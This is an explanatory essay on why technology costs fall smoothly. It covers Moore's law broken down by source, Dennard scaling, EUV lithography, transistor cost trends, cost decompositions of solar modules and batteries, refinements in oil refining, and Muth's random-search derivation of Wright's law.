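Technologies whose costs fall faster could have more frequent improvements, larger ones, or both. In the random-arrival model, drift is proportional to λs and volatility to s√λ, where λ is the rate at which improvements arrive and s is their size. Volatility is therefore proportional to drift raised to the power 0.5 if technologies differ only in how often improvements arrive, and to the power 1 if they differ only in the size of improvements. The measured exponent across the 53 technologies is 0.72, with a standard error of 0.06, which is clearly different from both.

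Eisler and colleagues illustrate the cases with coin tosses. If i coins are each worth 0 or 1, the standard deviation of the total grows as the square root of its average when i increases. If a single coin is worth 0 or i, the standard deviation grows in proportion to the average. If i coins are each worth 0 or i, the standard deviation grows as the average to the power 0.75, because the number of coins and their value rise together. By the same reasoning, an exponent of 0.72 would mean that a technology with ten times the rate of progress has about 3.6 times as many improvements, each about 2.8 times as large.

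Other mechanisms can produce the same exponent. Eisler and colleagues show that a moderate shared shock gives values between 0.5 and 1, because its effect is minor where the average is small and dominates where the average is large. They find an exponent of 0.77 for weekly rainfall at weather stations, and warn that an exponent alone can rule out some mechanisms but can't identify the right one. *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026) adds that an apparent in-between exponent can result from plotting components together when each follows a different curve from the lower exponent to the higher one.

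An even simpler possible explanation for technology costs is that volatility is proportional to drift, as it would be if faster technologies had larger improvements, and that input prices add a similar amount of noise to every technology. This noise would matter most for the slowest technologies, so it would flatten the relationship between volatility and drift and lower the exponent. Farmer and Lafond's straight-line fit, with its small positive constant, has roughly this form. The exponent therefore counts against the idea that there are no shared shocks and fast technologies differ from slow ones only in having more improvements of the same size, but it is consistent with several other explanations.

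### Why is the average itself constant?

Averaging, like the square-root argument for the random walk, does not explain why the trend stays constant. The model assumes that λ and s stay the same for decades.

Suppose the technology with 100 small improvements a year gets 5% fewer each year, because engineers use up the easy ones. After thirty years, it would get only about 21 a year. The cost curve would still look smooth, but it would flatten over time. Log cost would have fallen by 1.6 instead of 3.0, leaving the cost at 21% of its starting level instead of 5%.

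The model also assumes that each improvement removes a percentage of the remaining cost. If a typical improvement saved a fixed number of dollars instead, steady improvements would make the cost fall in a straight line, and the percentage decline would get faster every year until the cost reached zero. For the percentage decline to stay constant, the dollars saved each year must shrink in proportion to the cost. This could happen if the number of improvements per year and their percentage size both stay constant, or if more frequent improvements make up for smaller ones, but neither follows from the law of large numbers.

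## How many improvements lie behind Moore's law?

Cost data alone do not show how many improvements a technology gets, but for semiconductors the growth can be broken down by source. In the 1975 paper that lowered his forecast, Moore split the growth in components per chip since 1959 into three factors. The area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold. Finer lines, with narrower gaps between them, had raised the number of components per unit of area about 32-fold. Together these give a factor of 640, but the actual increase was 65,000-fold. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer device and circuit design.

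| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Average growth per year | Share of growth in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 21% | 27% |
| Finer lines and gaps | 32 | 24% | 31% |
| Device and circuit cleverness | 100 | 33% | 42% |
| All three multiplied | 64,000 | 100% | 100% |

Cleverness is what remains after dividing out the other two factors; Moore did not measure it. All three factors are also broad categories. Chips could grow only because manufacturers reduced the number of defects. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) says that many changes contributed to this reduction, including a switch from pressing the pattern against the silicon to projecting it. Cleverness included better ways of isolating components from one another, which freed unused area. Moore didn't count the changes in each category.

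Moore's breakdown also shows how growth slowed when one source ran out and nothing fully replaced it. The newest device in his data, a charge-coupled memory chip, had almost no wasted space, so he expected at most another factor of four from cleverness. He still delayed the slowdown in his forecast by about five years, because he knew that Intel had denser memories of this kind on the way. They never reached the market, because alpha particles from the packaging erased stored bits. Growth slowed immediately, to roughly the rate that larger chips and finer lines would produce by themselves, which Moore's 1975 factors imply is a doubling every 1.7 years.

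After that, the trend depended mainly on two factors, yet Moore found in 1995 that the contribution from finer lines had followed almost the same exponential for 35 years. Two or three factors are too few to average out into such a steady trend. If averaging explains the smoothness, the averaging must happen among the many changes within each factor.

### From components to costs

A larger chip holds more transistors but uses more silicon, so its size matters much less for the cost of each transistor. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, writes that cost as a product:

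cost per transistor = processing cost per unit area of working silicon × area per transistor

Without chip size, Moore's factors multiply to 32 × 100 = 3,200. This is consistent with his statement that the cost per function had fallen several thousand-fold, if the cost of processing each unit of silicon stayed roughly constant.

The area per transistor depends on layout and on lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a wafer (a silicon disc that manufacturers later cut into chips). If the lines and gaps become 30% narrower, a transistor takes up about half the area, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The industry calls each such generation of manufacturing technology a node.

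Manufacturers have kept the cost per unit area down by processing larger wafers, raising the yield (the share of chips that work) and keeping expensive machines busy. SemiWiki, an industry website, compares the same process on 200 mm and 300 mm wafers. The larger wafer costs $1,936 instead of $1,203 but has 2.25 times the area, so each square centimetre costs 28% less. In 1995 the average machine produced about 30% of the good wafers it could have produced, and by 2003 it produced 40%. More layers and processing steps raise costs.

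Even specialists at a single organisation have disagreed about how much each of these contributed. Goodall, Fandel and Huff, at the research consortium International SEMATECH, wrote in *Long-Term Productivity Mechanisms of the Semiconductor Industry* that gains from yield had reached diminishing returns by the mid-1970s, and estimated that larger wafers were worth about 4% a year. But Bill Spencer, of the same consortium, told a workshop that yields had improved by 4 to 5% a year "for a long time". He put total productivity growth at 25 to 30% a year and attributed nearly half of it to smaller features, according to the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002).

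Some of these sources have limits. Yield and machine utilization cannot exceed 100%. Wafer size increased every three to seven years until 1988, but the next increase took ten years. Intel expected 450 mm wafers around 2012, but Flamm reports that no one had introduced them by 2020.

If the cost per unit area stays constant, halving the area per transistor every three years lowers the cost per transistor by 21% a year. Halving the area every two years, which Flamm says the industry began to do in the mid-1990s, lowers the cost by 29% a year. The pace of new nodes therefore strongly affects the trend, and companies coordinated that pace through shared roadmaps.

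### Dennard scaling

Smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor without losing these benefits. *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (Rieger, 2019) summarises their rules.

Suppose engineers divide a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by 1.4. The current falls by the same factor, and so does the capacitance, which determines how much charge the circuit must move to switch. The switching delay is capacitance times voltage divided by current, so it also falls by a factor of 1.4, and the chip can run 40% faster. Power is voltage times current, so each circuit uses half as much. Twice as many circuits fit into the same area, so a square centimetre of chip gives off no more heat than before.

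This only works if the voltage keeps falling. A transistor that runs at a lower voltage must also switch on at a lower voltage, and as that switch-on voltage falls, the current it leaks when off grows exponentially. Dennard's team warned about this in 1974, in a passage quoted in *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*. Current also began to leak through the insulating layer beneath the gate, the electrode that switches the transistor, once the layer became thin enough for electrons to tunnel through. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the practical limits at about 1 volt and an insulating layer about 7 atoms thick.

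By the mid-2000s, the fastest chips gave off about 100 watts per square centimetre, more than the surface of a light bulb's filament. According to Flamm, clock speeds had stopped rising around 2003 or 2004. Chipmakers began putting several processors on one chip instead, which helps only with work that software can divide among them.

### One replacement after another

Transistors kept getting smaller after Dennard scaling ended, but engineers had to keep changing the materials and the shape of the device. Rieger gives dates for all but the last of the changes below.

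| Date | Change | What had become a problem | What the change did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Copper wiring | Thinner wires have more resistance | Carried signals with less resistance than aluminium |
| Mid-2000s | Strained silicon | Gates were no longer shortening as quickly | Let more current through a transistor of the same length |
| 2007 | High-k gate insulator | The old insulator was too thin and leaked | Allowed a thicker layer with the same electrical effect |
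| 2012 | FinFET | Leakage kept the voltage from falling | Turned the channel on its side, which improved switching and saved space |
| 2019 | Extreme ultraviolet lithography | Printing tools had stopped improving | Printed finer patterns with light of a much shorter wavelength |
| Late 2025, at TSMC | Gate-all-around transistor | FinFETs leaked too much current | Surrounded the channel with the gate |

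TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for firms such as Apple and Nvidia, began mass production with the new transistors in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to PhoneArena's *TSMC officially enters the 2nm chipset realm*.

Strained silicon and the high-k insulator are the clearest example of one improvement replacing another. According to SemiWiki, gate insulators became too thin to shrink further at the 90 nm node, so manufacturers strained the silicon to improve transistors until the high-k insulator was ready.

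Six major changes in 28 years are far too few to produce a smooth curve by averaging. Not all of them directly lowered the cost of a transistor, either. Copper, strained silicon and high-k insulators mainly kept smaller transistors fast and limited their leakage. Without them, there would have been less reason to shrink transistors. FinFETs did save area, but their contribution to density was modest. Rieger attributes density growth of 21% every two years between 2010 and 2017 to FinFETs and other ways of packing transistors more tightly, and 56% to finer patterns. On a log scale, tighter packing provided about 30% of the total growth.

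### Extreme ultraviolet lithography arrives late

The light used for printing limits how fine a pattern can be. The smallest repeat distance that one exposure can print is half the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The best conventional tools use 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 71 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) tools, which need mirrors instead of lenses, use 13.5 nm light and an aperture of 0.33, for a limit of about 20 nm.

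The industry had forecast extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography for the 65 nm node, which Intel first shipped in 2006. EUV entered high-volume production in 2019, at the 7 nm node. If transistor density had depended on the printing tools alone, it would have stopped rising in the early 2010s and then jumped when EUV arrived.

Engineers filled the gap by making better use of the old light. Patterns near the limit come out distorted, so engineers computed masks (the stencils that carry the pattern) with the opposite distortion built in. They also adjusted the phase and angle of the light to sharpen the image. Rieger estimates that image-sharpening techniques roughly doubled the tools' useful resolving power.

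Engineers used multipatterning to get below the spacing limit of a single exposure. One version splits a dense pattern between several masks, each with wider spacing, and prints them one after another. Another deposits material along both edges of each printed line, which turns one line into two. Together with the sharpening techniques, multipatterning reduced the achievable spacing more than fourfold. Spacing kept shrinking by about 20% every two years, and FinFETs and tighter layouts helped keep the number of logic transistors per unit area nearly doubling.

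The random-arrival model in the previous section assumed that improvements are independent, but the improvements behind Moore's law were not. *Exploiting Challenges of Sub-20 nm CMOS for Affordable Technology Scaling* (2015) describes how, without EUV, the industry depended on 193 nm light for over a decade and had to use more complex techniques. When a delay in one method leads engineers to work harder on another, extra progress in the second helps offset the shortfall in the first. Total progress then fluctuates less than it would if the improvements were independent.

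But this substitution was expensive. According to SemiWiki, a single litho-etch layer needs two masks at a spacing of about 60 nm and four at 40 nm. Rieger estimates that multipatterning raised processing costs per unit area by about 15% every two years, on top of a similar increase from other causes. The delay therefore raised costs but barely affected density.

Engineers have also been wrong about where the limits lie. In 1995 Moore could see no way for conventional optics to print lines narrower than 0.18 micrometres, but they later printed much narrower ones. He admitted at the time that people had said the same about one micrometre.

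### Which trends stayed smooth?

The number of components on the most complex chips has doubled about every two years since the 1970s, but other quantities have changed much less regularly. The table uses Rieger's figures, converted into the factor of improvement every two years.

| Improvement every two years | Before the early 1990s | 1995–2000 | 2010–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
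| Power per circuit | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Cost per circuit, best case | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The last row corresponds to cost falling by about 21%, 33% and 16% a year. Rieger took these figures from trend lines, which smooth out the fluctuations within each period. In his worst case for 2010–2017, costs rise because some designs use extra area to save power or gain speed.

Component counts stayed closer to a straight line partly because chip size made up for slow progress in density. Before the mid-1990s, density doubled only about every three years, and larger chips provided the rest of the growth in component counts. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) found the same for recent graphics processors, whose transistor counts kept up with Moore's law only because the largest chips got bigger. Making chips larger raises the component count but does little to lower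 the cost of a transistor.

Processor speed departed furthest from its old trend. Flamm measured how fast Intel desktop processors ran a standard set of programs, excluding mathematics-heavy ones. Their speed rose by about 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, 33% from 2000 to 2004, and 17% from 2005 to 2016. If people in 2000 had defined Moore's law by processor speed, they would have declared it broken within a few years.

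Even density seems to improve irregularly from one node to the next. According to *DeepScaleTool* (2021), Intel's 14 nm and 10 nm nodes each cut the area of logic circuits to 0.37 of its previous size, well below the usual half. However, the 10 nm node came about five years after the 14 nm node instead of two. A cut to 0.37 over five years amounts to halving the area every three and a half years, so the larger step did not make up for the delay.

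### Has the cost per transistor stopped falling?

Intel published its own breakdown of manufacturing costs in 2015. Flamm read the values off Intel's chart, which sets every quantity to 1 at the 130 nm node.

| Year of first product | Node | Processing cost per unit area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 130 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2004 | 90 nm | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
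| 2006 | 65 nm | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 2008 | 45 nm | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 2010 | 32 nm | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 2012 | 22 nm | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2014 | 14 nm | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

By these figures, the cost of a transistor fell by an average of 17% a year, although processing a unit of silicon became two and a half times as expensive. In the same figures, the area per transistor shrinks by exactly 38% at each of the first five steps. Flamm finds this puzzling and suspects that Intel used a long-run trend instead of averages from actual production. If so, some of the smoothness comes from the way Intel prepared the data.

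From about 2012, by contrast, several companies that design chips but pay others to make them complained that new nodes no longer made transistors cheaper, and Nvidia and AMD skipped a generation of manufacturing technology. In 2014, Zvi Or-Bach, head of a chip technology company, argued that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at the 28 nm node. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports a later analysis by Milind Shah of Google, who found that the cost had stayed flat since that node.

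Part of the disagreement is about which costs to count. Intel's figures cover manufacturing, and Flamm thinks they probably leave out research and development. A chip designer also pays for the design and for a set of masks. Flamm cites an estimate that designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million in 2004 and $270 million in 2014. Spread over 100 million chips, $270 million adds $2.70 to each, but over one million chips it adds $270. Transistors can therefore get cheaper for a large producer and more expensive for a small one at the same node.

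For the newest nodes, the public evidence is mostly reported prices and analysts' judgements. PhoneArena reports that TSMC charges $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer, compared with $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer. At those prices, a 2 nm wafer would need 50% more working transistors to match the old cost per transistor. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, gives the same 2 nm price but calls it an increase of about 66%, which implies an older price nearer $18,000 and a break-even point of about 66% more transistors. Hutcheson (2025), an industry analyst who describes himself as a champion of Moore's law for more than 40 years, writes in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* that the cost per unit area now rises faster than density. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, write that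 improvements in size, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl".

However, wafer prices are a poor guide to what wafers cost to make. Sohail (2026) reports in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* that the increase will also apply to older nodes, where the complexity of new technology can hardly be the reason. Shilov (2026) reports in *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* that Rapidus, a new competitor, plans to charge around $20,000 for a 2 nm-class wafer in 2027. TSMC's price may include a large margin, or Rapidus may be accepting a small one to win customers.

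Inflation matters too when progress is this slow. TechInsights' *Moore's Law broken?* argues that if density grows by only 7% over two years while inflation adds 8.2% to costs, the cost per transistor must rise. That is true in current dollars, but unit costs are usually adjusted for inflation, and on that basis the same figures give a fall of about 6.5%. The real cost can rise only if wafer prices rise faster than other prices, which TechInsights thinks is likely because manufacturing keeps getting more complex. The available figures are good evidence that the old decline of 20 to 30% a year has ended, but they are not precise enough to show whether the real cost per transistor is still falling slowly, has levelled off or has started to rise.

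## What made solar panels, batteries and rayon cheaper?

Moore divided progress in chips into only three broad factors. Researchers have divided the fall in the cost of solar modules and lithium-ion batteries more finely, and they have also listed individual innovations in solar power. These breakdowns help test the averaging explanation, which holds only if there are many causes, none much larger than the rest.

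### Cost as an equation

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, wrote the cost of a silicon solar module as an equation in quantities that engineers can measure. A module is a finished panel. It contains about 72 cells, each made from a silicon wafer. The cost per watt is what the manufacturer spends per wafer divided by the power that the wafer ends up delivering:

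C = [A·v·ρ·p + A·c + p₀·(K/K₀)^(−b)] / [(σ/α)·A·η·y]

The three terms in the numerator are the cost of silicon, the cost of other materials such as glass and metal paste, and costs that depend on the size of the factory, such as labour, electricity and equipment. A is the area of the wafer, v the thickness of silicon used to make it (including waste), ρ and p the density and price of silicon, and c the cost of the other materials per unit of area. K is the factory's yearly output, and p₀ is the size-dependent cost per wafer at a reference output K₀. With b = 0.27, each doubling of output cuts this cost by 17%. In the denominator, η is the module's efficiency (the share of sunlight it turns into electricity), y is the yield, σ is the power of full sunlight per unit of area, and α is the share of the panel that the cells cover.

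Making a typical wafer in 1980 took 52 grams of silicon, four fifths of which was wasted. At $126 per kilogram (in 2015 dollars), the silicon cost about $6.60. The wafer delivered 0.8 watts, or 0.6 after allowing for rejects, so silicon alone cost about $11 per watt. By 2012, a much larger wafer took 23 grams at $26 per kilogram and delivered 3.9 watts, so silicon cost about 15 cents per watt.

The cost of silicon per watt fell because silicon prices, waste and wafer thickness fell while yields and efficiency rose. These factors multiply, so the saving from any one of them depends on the others. Between 1980 and 2001, efficiency rose from 8% to 13% and the cost of a module fell from $29.07 to $4.08 per watt. The efficiency gain would have saved $11.18 per watt, or 45% of the total decline, if it had all come before the other changes, but only $2.55, or 10%, if it had come after them.

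Kavlak and colleagues use a value in between. For each of the three cost terms, they take the logarithmic mean of its starting and final values, (start − end)/ln(start/end), which for silicon is $3.48 per watt. They multiply this mean by the change in the logarithm of the variable. Efficiency affects all three terms, whose means add up to about $12.30 per watt. Multiplying that sum by ln(13/8), or 0.49, gives a saving of about $6 per watt, which is 24% of the decline. This way, the credits for all the variables add up to the actual fall in cost.

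The rule is exact if every variable changes at a constant percentage rate between the two dates, so the method assumes smooth change instead of testing for it. It also uses only three dates: 1980, 2001 and 2012. Silicon prices surged during a shortage from 2005 to 2008, but the surge doesn't appear in the results because it began and ended between two of the dates. The results can show how many causes contributed to the decline, but not whether each contributed steadily.

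### Shares of the decline in solar costs

| Variable | 1980 | 2012 | Share of decline, 1980–2001 | Share, 2001–2012 | Share, 1980–2012, in dollars | Share, 1980–2012, in log cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | 8% | 15.2% | 24% | 12% | 23% | 19% |
| Cost of other materials | – | – | 22% | 14% | 21% | 19% |
| Silicon price per kg | $126 | $26 | 18% | 3% | 16% | 12% |
| Silicon used (thickness, including waste) | 2.5 mm | 0.4 mm | 15% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
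| Wafer area | 90 cm² | 243 cm² | 11% | 16% | 11% | 13% |
| Plant size, yearly output | 1 MW | 1,000 MW | 8% | 36% | 11% | 19% |
| Yield | 75% | 95% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in factory costs (p₀) | – | – | −5% | 4% | −4% | −1% |

Efficiency contributed the most over the whole period, accounting for 23% of the dollar fall in cost ("almost 25%" in the paper's abstract). However, the dollar shares mainly describe the years before 2001, which had 89% of the dollar fall but only 60% of the fall in log cost. The last column therefore weights the two periods by their fall in log cost. By that measure, efficiency, other materials and plant size contributed about equally.

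Kavlak and colleagues suggest that this fairly even spread may help explain why the cost of solar modules fell so steadily, but it can explain only part of that steadiness. The effective number of contributors calculated from the shares is about six. If six equal variables fluctuated independently, their total would still fluctuate, in percentage terms, about 41% as much as any one of them. As with Moore's law, most of the averaging would have to happen among the smaller changes that make up each variable.

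Larger plants also went from a minor cause of the decline to the largest one. Log cost fell by about 0.094 a year before 2001, of which larger plants contributed 0.008. After 2001 it fell by 0.121 a year, of which they contributed 0.043. The contribution of all other causes together fell from 0.086 to 0.077 a year, so without the growth in plant size, the decline would have slowed a little instead of speeding up. That slowdown is uncertain because the 1980 cost is an average of two estimates, $22 and $36, but the larger role of plant size is clear.

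Kavlak and colleagues also sorted the savings by the activity that produced them. They attributed gains in efficiency, wafer area and silicon use to research and development, savings from bigger plants to economies of scale, and better yields to learning-by-doing. They split the savings on other materials equally between research and scale. By this count, research accounted for 59% of the cost decline, scale for 22% and learning-by-doing for 7%. Most of the rest came from cheaper silicon before 2001, when solar companies mainly used wafers that chipmakers had rejected.

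Learning's share is small partly because the category covers only small gains from repeating routine production. An improvement that needed a laboratory or an experimental production line counts as research. Sorting the improvements also involves judgement. For instance, learning may have helped to reduce silicon waste, which would raise its share. Kavlak and colleagues tried other plausible assignments, and their conclusions about which activities mattered most still held.

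### The innovations behind the variables

Efficiency is a single variable in the equation, but manufacturers raised it in many ways, including making purer crystals, texturing the wafer's surface and adding anti-reflective coatings. To identify individual improvements like these, Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues searched the literature and consulted industry experts for *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (2025). They looked for innovations since 1970 that affected at least one variable in a cost equation. This time the equation covered complete home solar systems, including the inverter (which turns the panels' direct current into alternating current), mounting, wiring, labour and permits.

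Researchers found 81 innovations that made solar power cheaper, about half of which affected the modules. Many came from other industries. Czochralski growth, a way of pulling a single crystal out of molten silicon, came from semiconductors, and the screen printing of metal contacts came from electronics. Others came from metallurgy, petroleum or glassmaking. The solar industry itself developed half-cut cells and software for assessing a roof remotely, and some cities and states introduced faster permits.

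Solar companies usually had to adapt the finished inventions they borrowed, which could take a long series of smaller improvements. Most of the metal pastes available for printing electronic circuits in the 1970s and 1980s did not suit a silicon surface, so the solar industry had to develop new silver pastes. Makers of optical equipment already had anti-reflective coatings, but coatings for solar panels had to survive years of weather.

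Kavlak and colleagues warn against using their innovation counts to estimate how often innovations arrived. About 40 innovations affecting modules over roughly five decades would average less than one a year, far too few for a smooth yearly curve, but the list is not exhaustive. A complete one would have to trace every input back to the mine. The number of innovations affecting a variable also does not measure how much they reduced costs, and the total depends on what counts as one innovation. Czochralski growth is a single entry, although it took separate improvements to the rod that pulls the crystal, the method of pulling, and the sensors that control the crystal's diameter.

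Manufacturers used to slice silicon with internal-diameter saws, which wasted a lot of material. In the 1980s they began to switch to wire saws, which reduced the silicon used by 44% and raised output by 30%. These changes would have lowered the cost of a typical 1980 module from $29 to an estimated $24 per watt. That is a drop of about 0.20 in log cost, as much as the average two-year drop for solar modules.

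The saving probably came gradually. A step of that size should be visible in the cost curve if it happened all at once. Early wire saws cut thin wafers more slowly, and the wafers were harder to handle in later steps, which reduced the yield. Until the mid-1990s, the wire, abrasive and other supplies also cost more than those for the old saws. Engineers took years to achieve the full saving by adjusting the wire's speed and tension, the composition of the abrasive, and other settings.

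Using less silicon accounts for $4.66 per watt of the estimated saving from wire sawing. In the earlier breakdown, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik attribute only $4.02 to all reductions in silicon use from 1980 to 2012, of which wire sawing was just a part. The estimates differ because the wire-sawing calculation applies the whole change to a module made in 1980, when silicon was expensive, whereas the breakdown spreads the change over decades in which silicon got cheaper and modules got more efficient. Neither estimate is wrong, but savings calculated the first way won't necessarily add up to the total decline.

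### Batteries and the size of the largest cause

*Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) applies the cost-equation method to cylindrical battery cells of one standard size. It estimates that the cost of storage capacity fell from about $810 per kilowatt-hour in the late 1990s to $210 in the early 2010s, in 2018 dollars. The variable that contributed most was the charge that the cathode, the positive electrode, could hold within the cell's fixed volume. This charge rose from 1.7 to 3.1 ampere-hours and accounted for 23% of the decline.

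That is the same share as efficiency had in solar modules, but the match means little. The cathode's capacity nearly doubled because manufacturers packed about 40% more active material into the cell and because each gram of it held nearly 30% more charge. Thinner foils and separators helped to make room. The equation treats some of these changes as separate variables, so Ziegler and colleagues grouped the related ones together:

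| How causes are grouped | Largest cause | Share of the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Single variables | Charge capacity of the cathode | 23% |
| Related variables combined | Charge density of the cell | 38% |
| All changes that raised usable energy density | Energy density | 48% |
| Activities | Research and development | 54% |

How causes are grouped can even change which one ranks first. Lower prices for cathode materials contributed 18% of the fall in battery costs, compared with 38% for charge density. But when the prices of the anode, electrolyte, foils, separator and casing are included, cheaper materials contributed 39%.

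Scale contributed 30% of the decline, the largest share after research, while learning-by-doing contributed only 2%. Ziegler and colleagues attribute over 90% of the research contribution, or about half of the total decline, to chemistry and materials science. This is a very broad cause, since it includes work on electrodes, electrolytes and manufacturing processes in many laboratories.

Some shares are also much more certain than others. When Ziegler and colleagues varied their data within plausible limits, the contribution of charge density stayed between 34% and 43%, but that of plant size and other factory costs ranged from 1% to 26%. Assigning the savings to activities such as research and scale adds further uncertainty. Cathode material became cheaper partly because manufacturers replaced some of the cobalt with cheaper metals, partly because processing improved, and possibly because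 production volumes grew. Ziegler and colleagues lacked the data to separate these effects, so they divided the saving equally among research, scale and other causes. Research remained the largest cause under nearly all the alternatives they tried.

### Rayon and oil refining

Older research compared breakthroughs with the smaller improvements that follow them. In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, Hollander (1965) used thirty years of detailed cost records from several plants where the American chemical company DuPont made rayon, a textile fibre. He estimated the effects of technical change and economies of scale separately, and found that technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the gain in efficiency. Economists often cite his study, along with John Enos's work on oil refining, as evidence that later improvements contribute about as much to progress as the original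 breakthrough.

In oil refining, the breakthroughs were new processes for cracking, or breaking heavy oil molecules into lighter ones that can be used as petrol. The first commercially successful process appeared in 1913, and by around 1960 refiners had introduced eight more, in three waves. Like the major changes in chipmaking, these processes were too few to produce a smooth cost curve by themselves.

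But a new process did not necessarily lower costs when it appeared. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, fluid catalytic cracking was no more profitable than existing processes when it reached the industry in 1942. It realised its potential through fifty years of improvements, none of which matched the original idea in brilliance. *Managing process innovation through incremental improvements* (1994) compared the returns in oil refining and likewise found that incremental improvements brought higher returns than the initial innovations. (Returns are only an indirect measure of costs, since they also depend on prices and sales.)

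### Can one rank the causes?

The later improvements to fluid catalytic cracking would have been impossible without the process itself, which makes it hard to say which contributed more. The answer depends on the rule for dividing credit, and we can't determine the right rule from cost data. Suppose a new process saves nothing at first, and later refinements save $10 per barrel. If each change gets credit for the saving that occurs when it arrives, the process gets nothing and the refinements get $10. If each gets credit for what would be lost without it, both get $10, and the credits add up to twice the actual saving. A third rule, which game theorists call the Shapley value, averages each change's added saving over the two possible orders of arrival, which gives each $5.

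A cost equation does not solve this problem, because its variables can affect one another. Thinner wafers save silicon and can also raise efficiency. Larger wafers spread assembly costs over more power but can lower the yield. In the equation, each variable's effect on cost is calculated separately, whatever caused the variable to change. The full effect of larger wafers would therefore have to include any yield losses they caused.

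The estimates also depend on the choice of equation. In 2006 Gregory Nemet attributed 46% of the decline in solar costs between 1980 and 2001 to larger plants, while Kavlak and colleagues later put the share at 8% for the same years. Nemet had treated all costs as dependent on plant size and left out materials other than silicon. In his results, the main causes were efficiency and plant size, while Kavlak and colleagues divided the decline among seven causes.

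How concentrated the causes are depends on how the cost decline is divided. The three largest variables account for 60% of the decline for solar modules, and the three largest groups of variables account for about 70% for batteries. Divided this way, the effective number of contributors is about six for solar and between four and five for batteries. When the same declines are divided by activity, the effective number is about 2.5 for both. Dividing them by individual innovation would give a much higher number, though nobody has measured the shares.

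Averaging smooths a cost curve more when more changes arrive independently of one another, so dividing the same causes more finely doesn't make the curve smoother. If a new production line brings ten changes into a factory on the same day, cost drops once, whether they are counted as one improvement or ten. Breakdowns based on two or three dates can't show how many changes arrived independently. The list of 81 innovations gives rough dates spread over the whole period since the 1970s, although the 1970s and 1980s seem to have been especially productive for modules.

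Breakthroughs and refinements are hard to rank by importance, but this matters less for explaining smooth cost declines than for the history of technology. The shape of a cost curve depends on when costs fall and by how much, not on which earlier idea made the fall possible. Fluid catalytic cracking would have left no visible step in a cost curve in 1942, even if every later saving depended on it. Such a breakthrough keeps costs falling by giving engineers something new to improve, and the curve stays smooth if they improve it gradually.

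## Why does trial and error produce a power law?

Engineers can improve a process such as fluid catalytic cracking by trying changes and keeping the ones that work. Since the 1980s, several researchers have modelled this as a random search and derived Wright's law from it. In their models, the rate at which improvements come depends on how good the current method is, whereas the random-arrival model assumes a fixed rate.

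### One part, one draw at a time

Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, explained Wright's law by random search within a fixed set of technological possibilities. In the simplest case, a product has one part, which costs 1 at the start. At each attempt, workers try a new method whose cost is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. They switch to the new method only if it costs less than the current one.

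After t attempts, the cost is the lowest of t draws. It is above some value x only if every draw was above x, which has probability (1 − x)^t. Summing this probability over all x from 0 to 1 gives the expected cost:

∫₀¹ (1 − x)^t dx = 1/(1 + t)

After many attempts, doubling their number halves the expected cost. If each unit produced brings one attempt, this is Wright's law with α = 1 and a progress ratio of 50%.

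The curve is a power law because each improvement makes the next one less likely. When the cost is c, the next draw has a chance c of being lower, and a lower draw halves the cost on average. Each halving of the cost also halves the chance that the next draw is lower. If that chance stayed constant, the cost would fall exponentially.

Few attempts succeed. Attempt number k succeeds only if its draw is the lowest of the first k. Each of those k draws is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance of success is 1/k. Over 1,000 attempts, the expected number of successes is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5.

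| Attempts | Expected cost | Chance that the latest attempt succeeded | Expected successes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 9.8 |

In a single run of this search, the cost therefore falls in steps. Between the 100th and the 1,000th attempt, the expected cost falls tenfold, but a run has an average of only 2.3 drops. The lowest cost in 2t attempts is equally likely to come from the first t or the last t, so each time the number of attempts doubles, there is a 50% chance that the cost does not fall at all. The smooth curve 1/(1 + t) is an average over many imaginary runs, but a real product goes through only one.

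A single history gives a smooth curve only if the product has many parts. If it has ten parts and workers search for improvements to each separately, the chance that no part improves while the number of attempts on each doubles is 1 in 1,024. So the smoothness still comes from averaging over independent improvements, but the search explains why the average follows a power law.

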